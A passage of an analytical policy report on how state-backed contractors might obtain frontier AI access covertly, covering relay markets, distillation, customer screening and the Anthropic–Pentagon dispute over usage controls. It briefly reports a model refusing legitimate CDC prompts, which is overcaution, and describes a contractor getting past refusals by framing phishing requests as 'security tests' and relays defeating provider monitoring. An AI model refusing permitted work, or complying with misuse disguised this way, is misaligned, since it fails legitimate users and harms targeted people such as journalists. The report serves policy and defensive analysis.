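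The best measurement of the market comes from Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious activity on the internet. According to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China ...*, the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000. The relays sat on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so an AI provider can't fix the problem by pressuring one or two hosts.

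The figure of 80,000 doesn't show how many sellers or customers there are. One seller may run many servers, and Qian found that some developers had built private relays precisely to avoid the commercial ones. The scan may also be incomplete. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer. If the researchers recognised relays by their software, they would have missed those that run something else.

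Team Cymru also found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to one cluster of 304 relays in the United States over eight days in late August. The researchers saw 17 relays send data directly to Anthropic, about 58 times as much as they received back. Large-scale automated querying could produce such lopsided traffic, but so could coding assistants, which send long files and often get back short edits. The researchers could not read any prompts or answers, so they could not establish whether anyone was copying the model or writing messages to steal a journalist's password.

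Customers of a relay don't always get the model they pay for. Qian reports that researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 relays and found widespread substitution of cheaper models. On a medical benchmark, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00 per cent, while Google's official service scored 83.82. Eleven of the 17 relays ran on the same family of gateway software, according to SOCRadar. That software is a legitimate product for spreading requests across accounts, as Willison (2026) notes, so finding it on a server proves little by itself.

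The audit covered seventeen relays, too few to show how common model swapping is across the market. Because relays can swap models, a receipt for Claude is poor evidence that the contractor used Claude. A provider accused of supplying an operation might truthfully answer that it never received the requests.

### What pooling hides and what the relay keeps

An ordinary account links a person or company to a means of payment and a history of requests. A provider that finds a suspicious request can review the account's earlier ones, and closing the account cuts off the sender, at least for a while. Pooling breaks this link because many customers share an account, so one user's phishing messages are mixed with other people's homework and code. The relay also moves customers between accounts to balance the load, which spreads one customer's requests over several histories.

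In the worked case, the provider's monitoring flagged one account in the second month. If the contractor had used a relay, its requests might have been spread across forty accounts, with too few in each to prompt a review. Closing those accounts would have cut off many unrelated users and only briefly inconvenienced the contractor.

The provider still receives the text of each request, and can read one that names an exiled journalist as easily from a pooled account as from any other. Anthropic reports disrupting misuse in seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. But when a request comes from a pooled account, the provider can't tell who sent it or what else that person asked for.

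The relay's operator may well be able to match requests to paying customers, because the latest version of the most common relay program includes user management, billing for each user and a feature for auditing prompts. Full prompts and answers also pass through the operator's server. Some Chinese developers told Qian that operators make their real profit by selling these logs, because records of good programming work are useful for training other models. Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that people package complete conversation records and sell them to model developers.

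China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned on 8 June 2026 that some relays keep and resell users' data, and that some send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose state secrets. The warning appears in a state television report, *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (王, 2026). Researchers including Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested more than 400 relays and found nine that injected malicious code into their answers, according to China Newsweek.

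A contractor that uses a relay therefore hides from the provider but exposes itself to the relay's operator. In the worked case, the operator could have read the twelve names and much of the stolen mail. A court with power over the operator might order it to hand over the logs, or a thief might take them. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* makes the same point, saying that operational security "cuts both ways". But the logs might not identify the contractor. Many sellers ask for no personal details, and Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) says cryptocurrency helps facilitate the market. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

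A careful contractor would probably prefer to run a private relay and keep the logs itself. According to SOCRadar, the security firm Mandiant has named relay software among the tools of a hacking group it tracks as UNC5673, which hints at this practice. This establishes that hackers use such software, but not that they buy access on the open market or work for a state.

### Pressure from the Chinese police

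Qian wrote in May that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, although relays without the required registration were illegal. But enforcement was already beginning. That month a Shanghai relay operator known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his business after police detained him for 37 days for obtaining model access illegally. Another operator told China Newsweek that his suppliers now required resellers to have an internet licence.

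The Epoch Times (大纪元), a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, reported in *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) that several relays stopped or reduced their connections to foreign models in August. It also carried a claim that police in Hangzhou had summoned and punished an operator and set a deadline for removing unlicensed platforms. The claim rests on a screenshot of a group chat in which the operator gave his own account. Two weeks later, the trade outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) described operators being taken into police custody and deleting their social media accounts overnight in *AI中转站的生死一梦*. The pressure looks real, but nobody has published figures for arrests or closures. The trade was still running in late August, when Team Cymru measured terabytes of its traffic.

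The police matter as much as the provider to a state's contractor, because a government that can close relays can also leave a useful one open or demand its logs. Reports from 2026 don't show China doing either, and its stated concerns were licences, fraud and data leaving the country.

### Concealed customers

The strongest evidence that large organisations have used these routes to hide comes from a dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...*, an advisory that accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over direct accounts, clouds, aggregators and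 relays, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

Anthropic had made a similar accusation in June, alleging that operators affiliated with Alibaba held 29 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fake accounts, The News International reports. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use, so the campaign would have stood out only to someone who could see that the accounts were connected. A US House committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users and firms had kept their access despite tighter controls by using proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries, according to ASIS International.

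Qian thinks the White House and Anthropic misread the relays when they described networks of proxy accounts as something AI laboratories built to extract models. She sees the laboratories as a small part of a much larger market, whose customers include students, professors, tech workers and hobbyists. Both descriptions can be true, since a laboratory can build its own network and still buy from the public market. But she is surely right about the typical customer, and a provider that finds a relay has no good reason to assume that a government or a laboratory is behind it.

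The advisory is also limited as evidence about deniable contractors because it concerns companies that were improving their own products. The agencies assess that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it, which is well short of hiring a contractor.

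The concealment did not last, because the agencies eventually named the companies, but a smaller operation could be harder to detect. The agencies advise providers to look for enterprise-scale traffic, heavy use relative to the subscription, and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. These are good signs that a company is copying a model, but thirty people reading the mail of nine journalists would produce few of them.

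None of this evidence shows a state's contractor buying access from a commercial relay. Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) documents Chinese espionage groups using shared proxy infrastructure from a common supplier for ordinary hacking. AI relays could serve such groups in the same way, and a model provider would struggle to notice.

### Models that nobody needs to sell

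Using an open-weight model requires no account that resellers could pool or the provider could suspend. The contractor needs suitable computers and people who can run the model, and it has to accept a model some months behind the best hosted ones. That lag may not matter much for sorting stolen mail or drafting a deceptive message. The interception platform in Mali, described earlier, kept working on a local model after Anthropic had banned the consultant who built it.

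Hidden purchases can also add to the capabilities that are freely available. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek has published the weights of both, so anyone may now be able to copy some of the capabilities that providers sold through accounts they could close. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, has warned that distillers can deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models, ASIS International reports.

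A contractor without its own computers would have to rent them. The hosting company would have a customer name and a payment record, but it would not ordinarily read what the customer asks the model to do.

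## Screening the customer and the customer's customer

Before a sale, a supplier can run a full check that covers the customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), the client it serves and how it intends to use the product. As part of the check, the customer also promises to ask for the supplier's consent before reselling. The reseller in the worked case checked little more than identity.

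A customer's identity is the easiest thing to check and often the least informative. The contractor is a real, registered company, so it passes. Its client matters most, but usually only the contractor can say who that is, and a deniable contractor has promised not to. Arms exporters, banks and armies have long dealt with buyers who might be acting for someone else.

### Certificates, correspondent banks and contract clauses

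Governments that license arms exports usually ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the final user, describes the purpose and promises not to pass the weapons on without the exporting government's permission. Buyers can break that promise, so some governments also carry out checks. Under the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, embassy staff check buyers before and after delivery. Switzerland introduced inspections after Swiss hand grenades sold to the UAE turned up in Syria in 2012. The UAE had given some of them to Jordan years earlier.

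Banks face a problem similar to that of AI vendors whose products are resold. A large bank often holds an account for a smaller foreign bank and moves money for that bank's customers, whom it has never met. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects the large bank to understand the smaller one's business and assess its controls before opening the account. It does not expect the large bank to screen every customer of the smaller one. But if those customers can use the account directly, the large bank must satisfy itself that the smaller one has checked them and can provide the results on request.

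An AI provider could reasonably owe the same duty towards its resellers. It would check how each reseller screens customers, and ask for the file when something looked wrong. The provider in the worked case had the power to demand the contractor's name but didn't use it.

Armies rely mostly on flow-down clauses, which apply the army's rules to the main contractor's subcontractors and to the firms those subcontractors hire. These clauses are easy to write, but they only work if somebody with authority finds out who those firms are.

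### The trucking contract in Afghanistan

The best-documented failure of this kind is Host Nation Trucking, a $2.16 billion contract under which eight companies supplied American bases in Afghanistan. *Warlord, Inc* (2010) reports a six-month investigation by the majority staff of the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs. The companies carried over 70 per cent of the goods supplied to US troops in the field, in 6,000 to 8,000 truck missions a month. A new clause made the contractor "responsible for all security".

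Several of these prime contractors owned no trucks. They hired Afghan trucking firms, which hired guards or left the hiring to yet another firm, often without telling the prime contractor. Many of these chains ended with a man called Commander Ruhullah, who had more than 600 armed guards and said he protected about 3,500 American supply trucks a month. He was the largest provider of security for the supply chain. Nobody from the Defense Department or American intelligence had ever met him, except when US special forces briefly detained him, and several prime contractors apparently didn't know that he guarded their trucks.

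The written rules were adequate. A Defense Department instruction of July 2009 covered subcontractors as well as prime contractors, and required the military to keep track of guards, weapons and shootings. But the officer in charge of technical oversight told investigators that his battalion had "zero visibility" into the subcontractors. For security reasons the guards could not enter the bases, so they met the trucks outside, often many miles away, and the army never saw them. It relied on the prime contractors to identify them. In December 2009, one company sent two lists of its security providers three weeks apart, and the lists only partly matched.

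Contractors also warned the army. Within days of the contract's start in May 2009, one company's country manager sent officers a presentation about a warlord who wanted $150,000 a month for access to a base. He asked them to fix the problem or authorise the payment in writing. Other companies reported similar demands at regular meetings. The battalion's commander replied that he would have to report any breach of the security rules to the contracting office, which only had the power to punish. When an officer emailed all the contractors that September to ask about "shake down money", apparently none of them replied.

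An AI reseller that reports a doubtful customer should be able to expect help from the provider. If reporting would probably end the reseller's own contract, it will keep its doubts to itself.

The subcommittee's staff found no direct evidence that the guards paid the Taliban, although many contractors believed it. Most of the trucks arrived, and few commanders wanted to disturb an arrangement that freed soldiers for other work. The staff recommended that the Defense Department hire the guards directly and write contracts that let it see what subcontractors were doing. Congress later gave officials access to subcontractors' records and let them cancel contracts that funded the enemy.

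Villagers along the highway knew Ruhullah as "the Butcher", and he talked to the subcommittee's staff in Dubai. The army missed him because it checked only the firms it paid. An AI provider that knows only its resellers would have a harder task, because some of the resellers' customers, unlike Ruhullah, will be trying to hide.

### Spyware makers that knew their clients

Makers of commercial spyware say they sell only to governments, so they generally know who the final user is. Their record suggests that knowing the client is not enough to prevent misuse.

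Hacking Team, a company in Milan, said it reviewed its customers and would not supply governments on international blacklists. In July 2015 an intruder published its internal files, which included an invoice for 480,000 euros to Sudan's intelligence service. Emails in the files showed that the company kept negotiating with an Ethiopian agency after Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had linked its software to attacks on Ethiopian journalists abroad.

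On 30 June 2021, NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, published a report saying that its human rights procedures had led it to turn down more than $300 million in sales. Less than three weeks later, Amnesty International and a group of newspapers reported signs of Pegasus attacks on 37 of the 67 phones Amnesty examined, some of which belonged to journalists. NSO disputed the reporting.

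These cases don't prove that vetting is useless, because outsiders see mainly its failures. A refused sale leaves no victims to find, and outsiders can't test NSO's figure. But both companies earned money when a customer passed vetting, and both relied on the customer's word about how it would use the product. An AI reseller that screens its own customers has the same conflict of interest, so the provider has good reason to check a sample of the reseller's files.

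### What AI providers check

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban on Chinese-controlled companies to any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries. It also covers any other entity whose ownership subjects it to control from such a country. Anthropic reasons that local law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate.

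Even a clear percentage needs interpretation when ownership has several layers. Suppose a company in an unsupported country owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of the customer. Multiplying the two stakes gives the parent only 36 per cent of the customer, yet it controls both companies. Anthropic's broader wording about control would presumably cover this case, but somebody would have to trace the ownership to notice it.

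The rule targets companies that a government could compel. A deniable contractor is often a private firm that works for a government by choice and has no ownership link to it. The founders in the worked case are individuals who used to work for State A, so a test of corporate ownership would miss them even if State A were on the list.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. Account sellers can get around this by using AI to forge documents and faces, or by having agents recruit real people in Africa and Latin America to complete the check. Qian cites an earlier trade in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that used them to verify people. A scan from Cambodia or Kenya sold for less than $30. If getting someone to complete a selfie check costs about the same, the check may deter a student but not a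 firm with a government budget.

Screening is stricter for the models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, at first about forty companies, and in June it extended access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The public version of the next model, Fable 5, came with extra safeguards that send flagged cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. An approved list makes it easier to ask whom an applicant is working for. When a member of a Chinese think tank requested access at a conference in Singapore, Anthropic refused. US officials told the *New York Times* that the Chinese government had almost certainly directed the request, although China's embassy denied any connection.

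A list of approved customers cannot by itself prevent unauthorized access. Bloomberg News reported that several people in a private Discord group got into Mythos without Anthropic's approval on the day the company announced it, using details from a data breach at another company.

Cloud companies are supposed to apply the provider's rules to their own customers, but the *Financial Times* report of July 2026 suggests that some Chinese-owned firms gained access anyway. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic then increased its efforts to detect indirect access. A flow-down clause could make the reseller do more of the screening at the time of sale. It would require the reseller to record each business customer's owners, client and purpose, give the provider that record on request, and forbid further resale without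 consent.

### The legal position

US sanctions law forbids dealing with listed people and companies, so in practice suppliers have to check names against the lists. Beyond that, US law does not appear to require an AI provider or reseller to establish who its customers are or whom they serve.

The US government came closest to requiring such screening in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule would have required them to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. The checks would also have covered beneficial owners, defined as individuals who hold at least 25 per cent of a company or exercise substantial control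 over it. In a company with five equal partners, each holds only 20 per cent, so a partner would count as a beneficial owner only by exercising substantial control.

The proposal would also have given American resellers the same duties as cloud companies, and required cloud companies to make their foreign resellers verify customers. The Bureau was worried that foreign resellers "might not track identity", which would leave investigators with nobody to ask. The Bureau took the duty concerning foreign resellers from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his own 2021 order on identifying foreign customers remained.

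As far as the public record shows, the rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Congress has since considered telling the Commerce Department to write much the same rule, which would make little sense if one were in force. A draft dated January 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require American cloud companies to verify foreign customers to determine whether "specified foreign entities" were training AI models in US data centres.

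Representatives Moolenaar and Gottheimer announced a bill of this kind in June, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). They also want to protect cloud companies that report misuse, because these companies currently face legal risk when they give customers' records to the government. The bill had no title or number when Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* described it.

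Two other bills address related problems. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud. The House had passed it and the Senate had yet to act in February 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to pass it in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8283* (2026), introduced in April, addresses the copying of American models. Under the bill, the government would identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

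In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a binding rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty passes with the chips, so a company that acquires them later can need a licence for a change of use even if it had no part in the original sale. That is a good model for resale, because the first seller often doesn't know the current holder.

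The November rule would not help the journalists in the worked case. It applies only when a data centre supplies such companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, and thirty people reading stolen mail need far less. The 2024 proposal was more suitable in that it was aimed at hacking, but it covered services on which customers can run software of their choice. It probably would not cover a contractor that only sends requests to a hosted model. Neither measure would require a supplier to ask an ordinary customer which client it serves.

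### False alarms

Screening every customer, rather than a few, can flag far more honest customers than fronts. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 are fronts, and that its check catches 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers. It would flag 180 fronts and 9,998 honest customers. The 90 per cent is generous, because people who set up a front prepare for the check.

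The check finds 180 of the 200 fronts (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 9,998 of the 999,800 honest accounts (1 per cent). If the provider applies the same check only to its 2,000 reseller and government accounts, and 40 of those are fronts, it finds 36 fronts and wrongly flags about 20 of the 1,960 honest accounts.

| | All accounts | Reseller and government accounts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
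| Fronts among them | 200 | 40 |
| Fronts caught | 180 | 36 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 9,998 | about 20 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are fronts | 1.8 per cent | about 65 per cent |

The check is equally accurate both times. What changes is the base rate, the share of fronts among the accounts checked. If p is the base rate, c the share of fronts caught and f the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, the chance that a flagged account is really a front is

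cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

If 0.02 per cent of the accounts checked are fronts, a reviewer would work through about 57 flagged accounts to find one. If 2 per cent are fronts, almost two out of three flagged accounts will be fronts. To do as well when checking all accounts, the provider would need a check that wrongly flags only about one honest customer in 10,000.

A narrow check cannot be the only one, because it misses everything outside its scope. If the 2,000 accounts are part of the same million, the provider catches 36 of the 200 fronts and never examines 160 of them. Customers would also learn which accounts attract attention, and a contractor could register as a marketing agency to avoid scrutiny.

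The provider could improve on this by running a cheap automated check on every account and having staff examine the 10,178 it flags. If the staff also catch 90 per cent of the fronts they review and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the honest customers, and their errors are unrelated to the machine's, they will flag 162 fronts and about 100 honest accounts. Assuming unrelated errors is optimistic, since a well-built front may fool both. Ten thousand manual reviews are expensive, though far cheaper than a million.

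Providers should probably check ordinary accounts lightly and look more closely when an account's behaviour gives them a reason. Resellers, suppliers to governments and customers who want advanced cyber abilities should have to name their owners, client and purpose from the start. The strongest cyber models could remain limited to approved organisations that may not resell access. Since a provider cannot see most of its resellers' customers, each reseller would need to screen its own customers in the same way.

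### Objections to screening

The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the 2024 proposal's effects on companies and on internet users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information (i2Coalition, 2024). The group's members would have borne the costs of the rule, but the privacy concern doesn't depend on their motives. An exiled journalist may have good reasons not to give a small reseller her passport, and a reseller's collection of identity documents would be a valuable target for a contractor like the one in the worked case. Qian also warns that when people sell images of their faces to account merchants, others can reuse the images to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people pictured to face the legal consequences.

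This is a strong argument against demanding documents from everyone, but a weaker one against asking companies that supply governments to say who owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself left national identification numbers out of its proposal because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary to establish identity.

Screening can also shut out honest users. On 12 June 2026, the US government prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not sort them by nationality quickly enough. It began restoring Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Screening could also exclude a law firm that may have a duty to keep its client's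 name confidential, or a new company that may have no record to show, and these smaller exclusions would attract less notice. A supplier could offer such customers a weaker model or a lower usage limit instead of turning them away.

Some companies that commented on an earlier version of the American proposal doubted that it would work, because malicious users were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. Qian's account of the relay market partly supports them, since people have begun selling ways around each new control. But evasion still costs money and involves more people, any of whom may talk, and a client that values secrecy above all may worry more about that risk than about the expense.

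Open-weight models pose a harder problem, because a contractor that every supplier turns away can still use one. Having only open models would hurt it most in finding new software flaws, where the best hosted models are still ahead. Strict screening therefore makes most sense for abilities that nobody can yet download. Providers would need to revise their list of screened abilities every few months as open models improve, because screening customers for a freely available ability inconveniences honest ones and stops almost nobody else.

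### The check applied to the worked case

| Part of the check | What the reseller had | What a full check would probably have found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Name, registration and payment details | The same, so the contractor passes |
| Beneficial ownership | Nothing beyond the registration | The founders' names and, with a little research, their careers in State A's security service |
| Client served | Nothing | A refusal to answer, or a lie |
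| Intended use | A promise not to hack or spy | "Media risk monitoring" |
| Resale | A promise not to share access | No breach, because the contractor delivered results and kept the access to itself |

None of these answers proves that the contractor is a front. Many retired officers run honest companies, and the contract does forbid this one from naming its client. But a security background and an unnamed client together would justify putting the account in the stricter group. The reseller could then require a director to sign a statement that no government was the client. A dishonest director might sign, but the false statement would be useful evidence later, and the reseller could no longer claim that it hadn't thought to ask about government clients.

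The reseller's best opportunity to stop the contractor came in the second month, when the provider warned the reseller of suspicious requests and the contractor replied that these were authorised tests. A genuine security tester has written permission from the owner of the system it tests. The contractor was preparing messages to trick journalists into giving up the passwords to their private email, and it had no permission from the journalists or their email company. If the reseller had asked to see written permission and called the email company to confirm it, the reseller could have closed the account about two months before State A arrested the two people named in the stolen mail.

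If the contractor had used a relay, nobody in the chain would have had much reason to ask. The provider's ownership and identity checks would have applied to whoever opened the pooled accounts, perhaps a stranger paid to supply a selfie. The company that rented a server to the relay operator might have known more. The 2024 proposal would have required an American cloud company to verify a foreign relay operator's identity, so investigators could have started with the operator's name, though they still wouldn't have had the contractor's.

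## What a supplier can control after the sale

In the worked case, the model ran on the provider's own servers, so the provider could read the contractor's requests and suspend its account. A provider that sells to a government through an integrator often has much less control. The integrator may install the model on a network that the government controls, and if that network is classified, nobody at the provider can see how the model is used.

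A supplier can try to keep control in four ways: a usage policy in which the customer promises not to do certain things, logs that show whether the customer keeps that promise, training that can make the model refuse some requests, and suspension of the service. The best public evidence of how these controls work in a military system comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin set out the technical facts, most of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They show that Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, differs greatly from the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

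| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Defense Department systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general policy | A looser policy, which the integrators accept. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |
| Logs | Safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens | A monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts |
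| Refusals | Trained into the model | Trained into the model, with some tailoring to government work |
| Suspension | Safeguards can sometimes intervene, and Anthropic can ban an account | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is in place |

Anthropic cannot see military users' prompts because they may contain target lists or the names of informants, which no army would send to a supplier's monitoring team. The company therefore hands the model to the department or its main contractor and has little part in running it after that. If a user broke the usage policy, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from the customer, the integrator or a newspaper.

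Refusals are the one control that still works when the supplier can't see how the model is being used, because they are part of the model itself. They are also crude, because a model that sees only the text of a request can easily refuse an honest user and still help a persistent liar. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look alarming when they come from a stranger. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange more suitable access for the agency. The contractor in the worked case got past refusals by calling its requests security tests.

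### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic first reached the military through other companies. In November 2024 it partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov through partners' platforms. In July 2025 the department also gave Anthropic a direct agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

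On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported the following month that the military had used Claude in the operation. Accounts of Anthropic's response conflict. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later appeal ruling, adds that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. But press reports that Anthropic itself gave the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid.

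Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly on 26 February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Both accounts could be true if an executive asked a question and the company had no complaint about the answer. The district court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to it.

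A provider that cannot read the prompts has to ask the integrator how the customer is using its model. In March, the Pentagon's Michael listed the executive's questioning among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. The previous section argued that a provider should ask for a reseller's file when something looks wrong, but other providers may now hesitate to ask about a powerful government customer.

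In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic drop every usage restriction and let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

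Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the service without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

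The government had much more power over the supply chain than Anthropic did. The Pentagon could order companies throughout its supply chain to remove a model, while Anthropic could not see what those companies were asking the model to do. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

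### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war.

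In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the law Hegseth had used in her case did not fit. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but by the time of the ruling the government had backed away from the idea that the company had a back door. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. Lin also noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here."

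The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It ruled on the other law, a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read this act to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well. He replied to the point about the missing back door that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one for ever.

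The two courts largely agree about the technology. Anthropic can't change the model the military already has, but it decides what the next one is like. Because models are out of date within months, this may be the most valuable control a supplier keeps. But it works slowly, and the government can test a new version before accepting it, or switch suppliers.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that the acts listed in the 2018 law, which include sabotage, point to deliberate deception, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse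 (2026), writing before the court had decided whether to rehear the case, predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He notes that the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The military kept using Claude for at least six months after Anthropic refused the new terms. The Pentagon had planned to remove it by the end of August but took longer because several of its systems relied on the model, according to the South Korean news site iNews24, which cites a BBC report of 5 October that use had ended. One of those systems was Maven, the Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. The Pentagon expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same period.

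In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview about Claude's reported role in American targeting, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International called the strike an unlawful American attack and said it killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei added that if the military had used Claude, the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

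Anthropic's policy forbids lethal warfare without human control, but that ban doesn't cover a system that suggests targets to an officer. Even with full logs, Anthropic would have had no breach of contract to complain about, because better monitoring can enforce only the restrictions a supplier has written.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a better chance of stopping its customer, because the customer's data was in Microsoft's data centres. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

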